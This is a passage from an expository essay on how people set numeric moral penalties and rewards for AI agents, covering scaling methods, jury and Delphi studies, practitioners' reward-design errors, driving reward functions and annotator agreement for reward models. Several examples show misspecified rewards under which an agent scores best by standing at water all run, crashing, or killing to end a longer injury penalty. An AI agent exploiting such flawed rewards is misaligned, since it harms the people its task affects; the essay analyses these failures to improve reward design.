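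The ratio of 3 from rating scales is probably too low, because these scales compress the range of answers, and the ratio of 15 from gambles is probably too high. In gambles, people are reluctant to give up something certain and tend to treat small chances as bigger than they are, so they accept too little risk, which makes mild states look milder than they should. The real ratio may well lie between 3 and 15, but that is a wide range for a designer who has to set a penalty.

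A simple curve, roughly a square root or slightly flatter, converts average gamble values into average ratings quite accurately. C's penalties relate to A's in about the same way, so C could share A's values but have filled in the table as if it were a rating scale.

The curve works only for averages. For a given health state, the correlation between a student's rating and the same student's gamble was only about .22, while gambles and time trade-offs correlated at .69. The students did the ratings ten days before the gambles, which must have lowered the .22 correlation, but ratings and willingness to pay correlated at only .25 even though students gave both in one session. Calculating what one designer would say about gambles from that designer's rating would therefore be unwise.

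A four- or fivefold difference between methods may also be unusual. Balázs and Brodszky (2026), in *Do we agree on health state outcomes?*, reviewed comparisons of the time trade-off with other measures and found small average differences, though agreement varied a lot between studies.

Willingness to pay did worst. Differences between students in overall level made up 31% of its variance, compared with 6% for ratings. Some students would give up very little money except to escape the gravest states, while others would give up nearly everything to escape a moderately bad one. The students seem to have used private units, as the mock jurors did, and the jury research couldn't establish whether such units reflect lasting opinions. *Test-retest reliability of the Online Elicitation* (2025), in which people valued health states on two occasions, suggests that often they don't. People's choices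 between pairs of states showed moderate agreement across the two occasions (a kappa of 0.64, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), but the factor that set the overall scale of each person's values had an intraclass correlation of only 0.12. The group averages hardly moved. If designers are similar, much of the difference in level between two of them would not persist in a second session.

### Turning choices into numbers

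People answer more consistently when they only have to choose, so a researcher might collect choices and calculate the numbers from them. Thurstone did this in 1927 in *The Method of Paired Comparisons for Social Values*, using 19 offences, from vagrancy to homicide. He gave 266 University of Chicago students all 171 possible pairs and had them underline the more serious offence in each.

Thurstone assumed that an offence seems a little more serious on some occasions than on others, and that these fluctuations follow a bell curve. If the average seriousness of two offences is close, the milder one will sometimes seem worse. The share of people who choose A over B therefore gives the distance between them:

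s_A − s_B = σ × z(p)

Here p is the share who say that A is worse, z(p) converts that share into standard deviations on the bell curve, and σ is the standard deviation of the fluctuations in the difference. If 84% choose A, the two offences are one σ apart, and if 98% choose A, they are about two σ apart. The data don't determine σ, so Thurstone used it as the unit of the scale. He put the zero at vagrancy, which the students considered least serious. The resulting numbers fitted the choices well. For instance, the predicted share calling seduction worse than forgery was 83%, and the actual share was 82%.

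The Bradley-Terry model, which the kidney studies used, is similar but gives each outcome a positive weight w:

P(A is worse than B) = w_A / (w_A + w_B)

If people choose A over B 90% of the time, the odds are 9 to 1, so w_A is nine times w_B. The logarithms of the weights form an interval scale, on which equal distances mean equal odds.

The weights depend on how noisy the designer's choices are, which is a problem if they are used as penalties. Suppose a designer says that an injury is worse than property damage 98% of the time. The odds are 49 to 1, so the injury gets 49 times the weight. If the designer's judgement then fluctuates twice as much, but their opinion of injuries stays the same, the logarithm of the odds halves. The designer now picks the injury only 87.5% of the time, so the odds are 7 to 1 and the injury gets only 7 times the weight.

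Distances on these scales show how easily people can tell two outcomes apart, not how much worse one is. Almost everyone would say that 11 deaths are worse than 10, so both models would put them extremely far apart. If the choice is unanimous, the distance is infinite. This is awkward for a table running from lying to killing, where unanimous choices are likely.

Krabbe and colleagues had a version of this problem. In 43 of their 78 pairs, one health state was worse by definition, so they left those pairs out and asked only about the other 35. Small changes in the data drastically altered the resulting scale, and they didn't publish it.

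One solution is to include a quantity with its own unit in the choices. In the kidney studies, the logarithm of the odds of choosing one patient over the other is a sum of the differences between them, each multiplied by a coefficient. Noisier choices shrink all the coefficients by the same factor, so the ratio of any two stays the same. Designers could compare bundles such as "one lie and three finished tasks" with "no lies and one finished task". Dividing the coefficient for lies by the one for tasks would give the number of finished tasks that make up for a lie. This number would not depend on how tired the designers were, provided they were equally tired throughout.

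Pooling several people's choices can hide how much they disagree. If people choose A as worse than B 70% of the time, everyone may lean slightly towards that view, or seven people in ten may be certain of it and the other three certain of the opposite. Either model gives the same distance between A and B in both cases. Thurstone called this a weak point in his argument, because he had one answer per person and had to treat differences between students as if they were variation in one person's judgments. *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange* (2020) makes the same objection to an earlier project that calculated one set of patient scores from everyone's choices, even though those choices varied greatly. Asking each person about the same pair several times would distinguish the two cases.

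Stone (2000), in *Thurstone's Crime Scale Re-Visited*, repeated the 1927 study with 260 students about 70 years later. The two sets of values correlated at .51, which Stone calls a remarkable similarity. That seems generous, since the old values account for only about a quarter of the variance in the new ones. Some of the change surely reflects real changes in opinion. Bootlegging, for example, seemed much worse during Prohibition.

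Best-worst scaling gets more information from each question. The respondent sees a few outcomes at a time and picks the worst and the least bad. With four outcomes, these two picks rank five of the six possible pairs. The simplest score subtracts the number of times people picked an outcome as least bad from the number of times they picked it as worst, then divides by the number of times it appeared. Nobody can be harsh or lenient overall, because everyone makes the same number of picks. But the scores have no natural zero, don't directly measure exchange rates, and depend on noise as paired comparisons do. Retest figures for moral outcomes are scarce.

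### What discussion does

A team of designers would probably discuss their penalties before settling on them. Schkade and colleagues tested the effect of discussion by putting participants into 509 juries, nearly all with six members. Each juror watched a video of a case and wrote down either a punishment rating from 0 to 8 or an amount of punitive damages. The jury then had 30 minutes to reach a unanimous verdict, and afterwards did the same on the other scale. Exxon also supported this research.

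Discussion made the large awards much larger. In the most serious of the 15 cases, the median individual award was $1.5 million and the median jury award was $10 million. In about a fifth of the juries, the verdict was at least as high as the highest award any member had written down before the discussion. Schkade and colleagues also conclude that discussion made small awards smaller. This effect is clearer in the ratings, where the average for the five mildest cases fell from 1.84 to 1.54 and the average for the five most serious rose from 5.06 to 5.36. Three of the median awards in the mildest cases couldn't fall because they were already $0.

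Psychologists call this group polarization, and there are two well-supported explanations. A group that leans one way comes up with more arguments for that side, so its members hear mostly reasons to go further. People also like to be at least as committed as those around them to whatever the group approves of, so they adjust once they learn where the others stand. Discussion will therefore probably make penalties heavier in a team that mostly favours heavy ones, and lighter in a team that mostly favours light ones. Groups drawn equally from opposite extremes tend to move towards the middle instead.

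On rough figures, a jury's verdict is more reliable than one juror's answer but less reliable than the average of six answers collected before the discussion. On the logarithmic scale, differences between cases explained 54% of the variance in jury awards, compared with 31% for individual awards. But each jury had six members, and averaging six answers should improve reliability even without discussion. If the 31% is treated as one juror's reliability, the Spearman-Brown formula predicts 73% for the average of six independent jurors. For punishment ratings, the same calculation predicts 76%, while the figure for juries was 53%.

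The Delphi method is meant to keep the useful part of discussion while limiting social pressure. Participants answer in private, an organiser sends round a summary of the answers, usually with reasons but without names, and everyone can revise. After a few rounds, the organiser takes the median or something similar. SoGive used a Delphi process to set its standard moral weights. Besides its figures for lives and income, these include £200 for averting a year of severe depression and £5 for averting the suffering of one chicken in very poor conditions. Under these weights, saving a life is worth as much as averting 25 years of severe depression or the suffering of 1,000 such chickens.

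SoGive's account gives these final figures but not the range of answers before or after the process, so it doesn't show how much people changed their answers or why. Anonymity should weaken the influence of confident speakers, but it can't remove polarization entirely, since research that Schkade and colleagues cite found that seeing other people's positions is enough to shift opinions. The first-round answers are worth keeping under any procedure, because they are the only independent ones.

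### Shared units and fewer answers

Some methods produce agreement by limiting the answers people can give. Designer A thinks a death is as bad as 20 injuries, and Designer C thinks it is as bad as 3. On a scale of whole numbers from 0 to 6, the largest ratio between two nonzero answers is 6, so A can't express a ratio of 20. If both designers rate the four wrongs 1, 2, 4 and 6, every statistic will show perfect agreement. Rankings and best-worst choices also hide this disagreement.

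The Phoenix juries show that matching ratings can hide large differences in dollar awards. Ninety juries settled on a punishment of 4 out of 8, and the middle 80% of their awards ran from $200,000 to $5 million, a 25-fold range. Some of this spread must come from private units, but some could be real disagreement about what "substantial" punishment means.

A method reduces differences in scale use without hiding disagreement if it gives all designers the same unit but lets them set their own exchange rates between outcomes. A single modulus, meaning one reference item with a fixed number, does this for differences in the overall size of their numbers. Fixing two items, such as a lie at 1 and a killing at 1,000, would also remove most of the difference in how widely they spread their numbers, but it would dictate how much worse a killing is than a lie, which is what they are being asked to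 judge. Gambles and person trade-offs do better because their answers don't depend on anyone's private unit.

Gambles give noisier answers than ratings. A single student's answers had a reliability of 0.58 for gambles and 0.77 for ratings. By the Spearman-Brown formula, a panel answering gambles would need about two and a half times as many people to be as reliable as a panel giving ratings. But ratings alone can't show how many injuries are as bad as a death, however large the panel.

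## Reward functions written by reinforcement-learning practitioners

Reinforcement-learning practitioners set a reward by writing down numbers, training an agent, watching what it does and changing the numbers. They rarely use gambles or rating scales. Booth, Knox and colleagues surveyed 24 practitioners for *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023) and found that 92% had refined their latest reward function by trial and error. Fifteen of the 24 had used a reward function someone else wrote. Two practitioners may therefore agree only because they copied the same numbers, as some GiveWell staff seem to have done with the published weight for fistula.

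### Thirty people and four numbers

Booth and colleagues also watched 30 people design a reward function for the same task. All of them had studied or used reinforcement learning, and most were doctoral students. The agent moves around a small grid for 200 steps, with food in one corner and water in another. It can eat only if it is at the food and isn't thirsty. On each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty, and only drinking removes the thirst. The stated aim was for the agent to spend as many steps as possible without being hungry.

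Each participant had to assign a number to four states: hungry and thirsty, hungry only, thirsty only, and neither. The simplest correct answer is 0, 0, 1, 1, which gives a point for every step without hunger. Participants had an hour, and those whose agents finished in the top ten earned a $10 bonus.

Sixteen of the 30 practitioners (53%) submitted numbers that failed to encode the task, meaning the best policy under their numbers did worse than it should in at least one layout of the grid. The test was fairly strict, because the numbers had to work wherever the food and water were. Twenty-five people passed when food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 14 passed when the two were as far apart as possible.

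The main cause was a misunderstanding of how rewards work. Most participants (83%) scored how good each state is, and only 30% mentioned that rewards add up over a run. One participant reasoned that being neither hungry nor thirsty is best, being both is worst, and avoiding thirst matters more than avoiding hunger, and so submitted 1 for neither, 0.3 for hungry only, −0.35 for thirsty only and −1 for both. The ranking is sensible, but the policy that earns the most reward under these numbers is to stand at the water and drink for the whole run.

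Some arithmetic shows why. When the food and water are furthest apart, the walk between them takes nine steps. Suppose the agent reaches the food without getting thirsty, eats for ten steps, then gets thirsty and walks back. It earns roughly

9 × 0.3 + 10 × 1 − 9 × 1 = 3.7

over 28 steps. If it stays at the water for those 28 steps, it earns up to 28 × 0.3 = 8.4, or about 4.8 if thirst strikes on one step in ten. The trip also assumes good luck, since the chance of reaching the food without getting thirsty is only 0.9⁹, or 39%. The participant chose 0.3 because being hungry isn't so bad, but it works as a wage that the agent can collect on every step.

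Another participant noticed this problem and said that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty was "not the way to go", but still submitted a reward function that gave 0.5 for that state. The function failed when the food and water were far apart.

Moral penalties can go wrong in the same way. Designer A subtracts 50 for an injury and 1,000 for a death. If the code subtracts 50 on every step that someone remains injured, the injury penalty reaches 1,000 after 20 steps. If the code also penalizes a death only once, an agent would get more reward by killing someone whose injury would last longer than 20 steps. A's table of penalties would not show this flaw, and A's moral judgements could still be reasonable.

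Booth and colleagues print four of the final submissions. Every run lasts 200 steps, so adding a constant to all four numbers in a submission, or multiplying them by a positive constant, leaves the best policy unchanged. Each submission can therefore be rescaled to run from 0 (its worst state) to 1 (its best).

| | Hungry and thirsty | Hungry only | Thirsty only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The stated aim | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
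| Participant 20 | 0 | 0.19 | 0.10 | 1 |
| Participant 23 | 0 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 1 |
| Participant 25 | 0 | 0.65 | 0.33 | 1 |
| Participant 28 | 0 | 0.48 | 0.38 | 1 |

These four reward functions illustrate problems, so they may not be typical of the 30. They agree about the best and worst states, but the values they give to being hungry only differ more than threefold. None of them rewards being thirsty only more than being hungry only, even though the task counts only hunger. Their average doesn't either, so a larger panel of similar people would probably not correct this. The agent can still succeed, because it is rarely thirsty without also being hungry.

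### Numbers tuned to the software

Trial and error adds a source of disagreement unrelated to values. Participants tried about four sets of numbers each. Booth and colleagues looked at the 22 people who tried several sets and whose final choice worked in at least the easiest layouts. Fifteen of them had rejected a set that performed much better than their final choice with at least one of three standard learning algorithms.

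Participant 20, for example, submitted −5, 15, 5 and 100 after trying −0.1, 0.1, −0.1 and 1. With one algorithm, the rejected numbers led to a total score of about 138,000 over training, and the submitted ones to about 1,000. The two sets are similar when rescaled to run from 0 to 1, so the gap probably arose because the submitted numbers are 50 to 150 times larger in magnitude. A larger scale doesn't change which policy is best, but it can stop an algorithm from finding that policy. Two designers who agree on every exchange rate may therefore have good practical reasons to write numbers of very different sizes.

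In separate experiments without participants, Booth and colleagues trained agents on 5,196 reward functions for this task at different discount rates. The rankings of the functions at rates of 0.99 and 0.8 had a correlation of 0.07. Designers who tuned their numbers at different discount rates would therefore have little reason to end up with the same ones, even if they wanted the same behaviour. Booth and colleagues take their results as support for inverse reward design, which treats the numbers a designer writes as evidence of what the designer wants rather than a perfect specification.

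The grid has no moral content. Failures were identifiable in the study only because the task had an agreed measure of success, and there is no such measure for moral penalties.

### Designing for someone else's preferences

A newer experiment removed differing values as a cause of disagreement by having every participant match the same expert's preferences. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) asked 11 practitioners to set eight weights for Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft that has to touch down on a pad. The weights covered things like crashing, landing safely and using the engines. The expert had watched pairs of video clips and picked the better landing in each, and participants saw 15 of these pairs.

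Six of the participants also received a score for how well their current weights matched the expert's choices. Without ties, the score is

(pairs that agree − pairs that disagree) / all pairs

so weights that match the expert on 12 of 15 pairs score (12 − 3)/15 = 0.6. The other five saw only the total reward that their weights gave each clip. Agents trained on the final weights landed on the pad 63% of the time in the group with the score and 20% in the group without it.

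Success rates differed greatly between people. The 20% average had a standard error of 20 percentage points, about the largest possible for five success rates with that average, so one person's agents must have landed on the pad nearly every time and the other four people's hardly ever. All five were trained practitioners with the same instructions, trying to satisfy the same expert, and each had adjusted their weights about 50 times. Five people are too few to estimate a failure rate, but the result shows that designers can produce very different agents without disagreeing about what they want.

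*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025), an earlier study with 11 participants, used the hungry-and-thirsty grid. Participants only had to choose between finished reward functions, and the study reports that the score raised their success in choosing a good one by 41%.

The score would help with moral penalties only if the pairs were well chosen, because it uses only the order of each pair. Designers A and C rank lying, property damage, injury and death identically, so pairs of single wrongs would give both a perfect score. A more useful pair would compare five cases of property damage with one injury. A's penalties are 25 for the property damage and 50 for the injury, so A prefers the property damage, while C's are 15 and 10, so C prefers the injury. An expert's ranking of that pair would contradict one of them.

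People without training can also write working rewards for simple tasks. In *Goals vs. Rewards*, Rani, Booth and Sreedharan (2025) showed videos of a robot or a self-driving car to 15 people, most of whom had never taken an AI course. The participants tried to specify the behaviour they saw both as a goal, by listing the facts that should be true at the end, and as a table of rewards. They got 47% of the reward tables right but only 18% of the goals. Many had listed things that were true only partway through, such as the robot holding a suitcase that it later put down. In two later versions of the experiment, people got roughly 70% right with both goals and rewards.

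The 47% isn't comparable to the matching success rate of Booth and colleagues' trained participants, because Rani and colleagues used tasks with no element of chance and required a table to reproduce only one video.

Another 15 people did the reverse task. They saw a correct reward table and picked which of three videos showed the behaviour it would produce, and they were right 91% of the time. Picking from three videos is easier than filling in a table, so the gap exaggerates the difference in skill. Still, designers might catch more of their own mistakes if they could compare the behaviour that different penalties would cause before choosing one.

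### What a collision costs

A car crash is a moral outcome, unlike an agent's hunger in a gridworld. Knox and colleagues closely studied ten published reward functions for driving. Nine allowed a comparison between a trip that crashes halfway and a car that stays parked, and seven of those nine gave the crashed trip the higher return.

In one of the seven reward functions, ten times a second, the agent receives points equal to its speed in kilometres per hour. It earns nothing while parked and 18,000 points for driving half a kilometre at 60 km/h. It loses 100 points for hitting a vehicle or a pedestrian and 1,000 for each second in the wrong lane. If it spends one second of that drive in the wrong lane and crashes at the end, it still earns 16,900 points.

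This is the only one of the ten functions with a penalty that depends on what the car hits. It subtracts 100 for a vehicle or a pedestrian and 50 for anything else, such as a tree. It also subtracts 100 for every tenth of a second on the pavement, so a full second there loses as many points as hitting ten pedestrians, which the designers surely did not intend.

Each of the two functions that scored parking above a certain crash has an indifference probability, the chance of a crash at which driving is exactly as good as staying parked. In one of them, the agent must cross a junction, and it loses 0.01 on every 0.2-second step, loses 10 for a collision and gains 1 for getting across. Knox and colleagues assume that a successful crossing takes four seconds and that a parked car waits for the full 20 seconds allowed.

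- Successful crossing: 1 − 20 × 0.01 = 0.8
- Crash halfway: −10 − 10 × 0.01 = −10.1
- Staying parked: −100 × 0.01 = −1

If q is the indifference probability, then

−1 = q × (−10.1) + (1 − q) × 0.8

so q is 1.8/10.9, or about 16.5%. This amounts to 5.06 successful crossings for every crash, plus the half crossing that ended in the crash. Each crossing is about 20 metres long, so the function treats driving as worthwhile as long as the car goes at least 0.11 km per collision.

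With a collision penalty of X instead of 10, the same calculation gives X/90 km per collision, so each extra point of penalty raises the required distance by about 11 metres. The stricter of the two functions required 1.02 km, still about 2,000 times less than drunk teenage drivers manage. Requiring the agent at the junction to match those drivers would have taken a penalty of roughly 180,000. A penalty of 10 probably looked severe next to a reward of 1 for success. Feeling that a crash is "much worse" than a success is good does little to help designers choose numbers this large.

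The collision penalties range from zero to more than 2,000 points. The table also shows how much ordinary driving would offset each penalty, using Knox and colleagues' assumptions about speed.

| Task and main source of reward | Points lost in a collision | What earns them back |
|---|---|---|
| Racing game, paid for speed | 0 | Nothing to earn back |
| City, paid for distance | 0.00002 | A millionth of a second |
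| City, paid for matching a target speed | 1 | 0.1 seconds |
| City, paid for speed | 100 | 0.17 seconds |
| Roundabout, paid for speed | 10 | 0.2 seconds |
| Motorway, paid for speed | 10 | 0.3 seconds |
| City, paid for keeping clear of others | 50 | 7 seconds |
| Junction, paid for getting across | 10 | 12.5 successful crossings |
| Crowded street, charged for time | 2,326 at walking pace | Nothing (equals 39 minutes of delay) |

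Three of the functions subtract exactly 10, but the penalty's weight depends on the other rewards in each function, so the matching numbers don't show agreement. The penalty cancels the reward from a fraction of a second of driving on the roundabout, and from a dozen safe crossings at the junction. A penalty of 100 in the city cancels the reward from less driving than a penalty of 10 on the roundabout.

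The penalty is also only part of what an agent loses in a crash, because a crash usually ends the run. In the city function that rewards speed, a car that crashes halfway earns 19,100 points less than one that arrives safely. The collision penalty accounts for 100 of those points, and the lost reward for the rest of the drive accounts for 18,000. Designers who saw their agents avoiding crashes may have seen no need for a larger penalty.

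The designers may also have kept penalties low on purpose. An untrained agent crashes often, and if the penalty for each crash is very large, it may learn never to move. All eight teams that told Knox and colleagues about their methods had tuned their rewards by trial and error. Knox and colleagues propose starting with a small collision penalty and raising it to its true value as the agent improves, which would keep the needs of training separate from the judgement of how bad a crash is.

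The table is poor evidence of how far designers agree, because they used different roads and simulators, and some rewarded the agent thirty times a second while others did so once a second. Comparing published crash penalties would mostly measure these differences rather than how far researchers disagree about how bad crashes are.

Knox and colleagues suggest expressing all outcomes, such as collisions, fuel and delays, in money. The US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020, a figure a designer could use directly. Designers would then no longer each use their own units, but they would still have to decide whose willingness to pay should count. IDinsight's survey in Kenya and Ghana put the value for a young child at about $40,800, roughly 1/280 of the US figure. Few designers would accept that an agent should take 280 times the risk with a poor child's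 life.

### Penalties in research on ethical agents

Some published penalties for unethical behaviour look like conventions. In the Craftax experiments, the penalty is 10 points both for killing an animal and for taking one unit of wood too many, and careful thought is unlikely to have produced the same number for each.

Ethical embedding calculates the smallest weight that guarantees ethical behaviour. The penalty for a lie must be slightly more than the agent gains by lying, so it is just over 1.5 points if lying earns 1.5 extra points, and just over 15 if lying earns 15. Designers who agree on the environment and on which behaviour counts as ethical will get the same weight. But that weight reflects how tempting a lie is in that environment, so it doesn't help an agent that has to choose between a lie and an injury.

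Another approach takes the numbers from economic theory. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) uses *homo moralis*, a model of a person who cares partly about their own payoff and partly about doing the right thing. In the standard version, the second part is the payoff the person would get if everyone acted the same way, weighted by a number κ between 0 and 1. Researchers then calculate the best action in a game and train a language model to choose it.

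This reduces a whole table of penalties to one number, κ, but a small difference in κ can reverse what an agent does. In one prisoner's dilemma, two people who cooperate get 3 each, two who defect get 1 each, and a lone defector gets 5. Against someone who cooperates, cooperating is worth 3 and defecting is worth 5(1 − κ) + κ, or 5 − 4κ, so the agent should cooperate if κ is above 0.5. Designers who chose 0.4 and 0.6 would therefore train agents that do opposite things.

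Designers can also reward a style of moral reasoning instead of assigning a number to each wrong. *MoralReason* (2025) describes language models trained with rewards for following utilitarian, deontological (based on duties and rules) or virtue ethics. Training shifted the models' preferences towards utilitarian or deontological ethics but had little effect for virtue ethics, apparently because the original model already leaned that way. With this method, a designer doesn't need to decide how many lies equal an injury, but does need to choose a moral theory, and people may disagree even more about that.

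### Rewards written by language models

Language models can now write reward functions. *Uncertainty-aware Reward Design Process* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes two earlier systems. Eureka has a model write reward code and improve it over successive rounds, and Text2Reward produces code that people can refine with feedback. Yang and colleagues found that language models were good at choosing what to reward but worse at choosing how much. This resembles the gap between people's ordinal and cardinal judgements. The models' gap may have narrowed, since today's models are much stronger than those of mid-2025.

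In their own system, a language model generates the components of the reward, such as a bonus for moving closer to an object, and a separate program sets the size of each by Bayesian optimisation. The program tries some numbers, builds a statistical model of the results and uses it to choose the next numbers to try. The system produced better rewards than existing methods across 35 simulated tasks.

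Bayesian optimisation works here because a simulator can measure whether a robot has succeeded, and it would not work for moral penalties without a similar measure. If the program is scored only on finished tasks, it will select whichever penalty for lying produces the most of them, which could easily be zero. To get a sensible penalty, someone would first have to decide how many finished tasks a lie outweighs, which is the problem the optimisation was meant to solve.

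Yang and colleagues also measure how sure a language model is about each component. They ask for several reward functions and calculate

uncertainty = 1 − (samples that contain the component / all samples)

where near-identical components count as the same. A component that appears in eight of ten samples has an uncertainty of 0.2. They treat consistent answers as more reliable, which is reasonable for finding components that need more work. But ten samples from one model are more like one designer answering ten times than like ten designers, so they say little about whether another model would agree.

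*Hierarchical Reward Design from Language* (Qian, Diaz and colleagues, 2026) translates what people say they want, including how an agent should carry out a task, into rewards. People don't have to choose numbers, but an instruction such as "avoid hurting anyone, and don't lie unless you have to" contains no exchange rate between harm and lying, so the translation has to supply one. Designers A and C could both give that instruction and receive identical penalties, even though their own exchange rates differ widely.

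## Agreement among annotators who rate or compare morally loaded items

Many moral rewards come from annotators, who label or compare examples one at a time, rather than from a designer who writes out a table of penalties. Several annotators often judge the same example, so comparing their judgments shows directly how far people agree. Some of their labels closely resemble penalties for an agent.

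### Severity labels in text games

Jiminy Cricket is a set of 25 text adventure games, mostly from the 1980s, in which the player types commands. For *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues, 2021), a group of students spent six months reading the games' source code and labelling every morally relevant event. Each of the 12 possible labels records whether the event is good or bad, whether it affects the player or others, and how severe it is on a scale from 1 to 3.

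Two annotators independently categorised 42 events from three of the games to check the labels. They always agreed about whether an event was good or bad and for whom, and they agreed on the full label for 95% of the events (about 40 of 42).

Both annotators worked from the same list of examples, which assigns a severity of 3 to killing a person, rape and torture; 2 to injury, theft, destroying something of value and killing an animal; and 1 to lying, trespassing and rudeness. A failed attempt counts one level lower than the completed act. The annotators looked for the closest example on the list, so the 95% agreement shows that two people can apply the list in the same way. It doesn't show that they would have written the same list, and it is even weaker evidence that they would choose the same penalties if they could use any number.

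Three levels can hide disagreement, just as a scale from 0 to 6 can. Designers A and C would both give lying a 1, property damage and injury a 2, and killing a 3, even though their exchange rates are very different. The list also puts property damage and injury on the same level, although A considers an injury ten times as bad.

Hendrycks and colleagues describe Jiminy Cricket's three severity levels as ordinal, and mention that someone might want to weight murder 100 times as heavily as theft. Their own immorality score adds up the levels, so one murder counts as much as three lies. When penalizing the agent's reward, they ignored severity and subtracted 0.5 for any immoral action. Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, ran simulations in which an action's reward could be anything from −3 to 3, a range they took from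 Jiminy Cricket's levels. Ranks can easily come to be treated as ratios of severity in this way, without anyone having judged that a killing is three times as bad as a lie.

In *Aligning to Social Norms and Values in Interactive Narratives* (2022), Ammanabrolu, Jiang and colleagues tested the labels on a larger group. They recruited 71 workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and collected five judgements on each of 210 excerpts from the games. They showed the workers the same list of examples, but told them that there was no right or wrong answer and that they should use their best judgement.

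| What has to match | Worker and original label | Two workers | Two workers, by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good or bad | 67% | 83% | 76% |
| Good or bad, and for whom | 50% | 70% | 57% |
| Both of these and severity | 24% | 35% | 22% |

The last column shows the chance agreement that the published alphas imply. Pairs of workers agreed 83% of the time about whether an action was good or bad, but alpha was only 0.30, presumably because most excerpts showed something bad, which made chance agreement high. For the full label, alpha was 0.17. These figures also somewhat overstate agreement, because two workers counted as agreeing if any of their labels overlapped.

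The 24% isn't directly comparable with the original 95%. The students labelled each act regardless of its circumstances, so breaking into a house always counted as bad, while the workers also read the 15 turns that led up to the act and had much less training. But the workers all read the same excerpts and the same list, so differences in context can't explain why two workers gave the same full label only 35% of the time.

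Ammanabrolu and colleagues ignored severity when they scored their agents, and report that the trends were the same when they included it. This is only mildly reassuring for someone setting penalties, because three severity levels can make one event count at most three times as much as another, whereas A's penalties differ by a factor of 1,000.

### Three people rate 229 acts

Agreement on severity was much higher in a newer study by Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), *Is LLM's Moral Decision Compositional?* Three people independently rated 229 acts on a five-level scale, from −2 for extreme harm or grave crimes to +2 for exceptional and often self-sacrificing virtue. Pairs of raters gave the same rating 88.8% of the time, and all three agreed on 191 of the acts. Alpha, calculated for an ordinal scale, was 0.948.

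The scale came with written definitions and an example for each level. Punching a friend during an argument is a −1, for instance, and returning a lost wallet with the cash inside is a +1. The choice of acts must also have helped, because a wide spread of acts raises alpha, just as it raises an ICC. The researchers took most of the acts from published studies but added 80 to fill the two extreme levels.

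This scale also conflicts with the Jiminy Cricket list, which treats killing an animal as one level less severe than killing a person. The newer scale gives poisoning a neighbour's dog to make it suffer as its example of a −2, and has no more severe level for murder. Two teams using different guides could each reach excellent agreement and still assign different penalties, because the people who wrote the guides had already made the difficult decisions about severity.

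Zhang and colleagues also ran an experiment on trade-offs, in which 25 people read about pairs of individuals and chose the morally better one. Each individual had done two things. In five comparisons, one individual was clearly better, for example having done two heroic acts while the other had done two minor good deeds. In five others, one had done something heroic and also committed a minor wrong, while the other had done two minor good deeds.

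If the ratings could be added, the two minor good deeds would beat the flawed hero by 1 + 1 = 2 to 2 − 1 = 1. Instead, participants chose the flawed hero 62% of the time. The 95% interval runs from 49% to 76%, so the group was close to evenly split. Based on the published counts, two randomly selected participants made the same choice 84% of the time when one individual was clearly stronger, but only 52% of the time when the choice involved a trade-off, close to the 50% expected from coin tosses.

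People may agree more easily about outcomes than about who is the better person. Still, the high alpha for single acts is weak evidence that they would agree about trade-offs, which an agent with a reward function makes constantly.

### Agreeing on the facts and not on the decision

Shafiei, Li and Tsvetkov (2026), in *Moral Safety in LLMs*, had three annotators label 100 everyday dilemmas. In one, a teacher sees a colleague, who is a close friend, bullying students and must decide whether to report it. The annotators said which option was better for the person described, here the friend. They also said what the teacher should do, first from the dilemma alone and then after reading about the negative consequences of each option.

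The annotators agreed almost perfectly about who benefits, with a kappa of 0.92, and pairs of them agreed 94% to 98% of the time. They agreed much less about what to do. Kappa was 0.32 before they read the consequences and 0.36 afterwards, and pairs agreed 65% to 69% of the time.

Since the annotators understood the dilemmas the same way, misreading can't explain much of their disagreement about what to do. Uncertainty about consequences doesn't seem to explain much of it either, because reading about the consequences barely reduced it. Occasion error probably explains some of it. But in Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's retest, only 14% of people switched sides on an average dilemma, while these annotators disagreed about a third of the time. The two studies used different dilemmas, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that more than half of the disagreement is real.

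If designers are similar, they will mostly agree about whom a lie harms and often disagree about whether it is worth telling.

### How comparisons become rewards

Language-model developers often collect comparisons instead of ratings. An annotator reads a prompt and two responses, then picks the better response. The developers use many such choices to train a reward model, a second model that gives any response a score. The usual method is the Bradley-Terry model in a slightly different form. If the scores of two responses are r_A and r_B, then

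P(A is preferred) = 1 / [1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)]

Training adjusts the reward model's scores to make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible. The language model then learns by reinforcement learning, with these scores as its reward. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) notes that a reward model's preferences may be less rich and accurate than people's, but describes them as the ones that control what the language model produces.

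The formula calculates a moral reward from how often annotators make the same choice, so nobody chooses the number directly. If 80% of annotators prefer an honest response to a lie, the gap between the two scores will be about ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.4. If 99% prefer a refusal to a response that helps a poisoner, the gap will be about ln(0.99/0.01) = 4.6. The language model is then trained as if helping a poisoner were about 3.3 times as bad as lying, although no annotator gave an opinion on that ratio. Disagreement among annotators makes a penalty smaller, whether they were careless or really hold different values.

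### How often annotators agree

Recent studies often report that two annotators choose the same response about 80% of the time. *LegalRewardBench* (2026) found roughly this agreement rate in a double-blind check of 5% of its pairs of legal answers, which annotators compared using a rubric. *TaP* (2025), a framework for generating preference data (unrelated to *TAP*), found nearly 80% agreement among people on 300 pairs and gives 60% to 75% as a benchmark. If both answers are equally common, 80% agreement is a kappa of 0.6. Few of these pairs are moral choices, so agreement on moral questions could well be lower.

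Better instructions can raise agreement. *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025) had three annotators compare responses from models that handle both images and text. When the researchers improved the instructions, the proportion of comparisons without disagreement rose from 63% to 75%, so some of the original disagreement must have been about what the task was. Clearer instructions would probably help with moral comparisons too, but they could also produce agreement by specifying which moral considerations should take priority.

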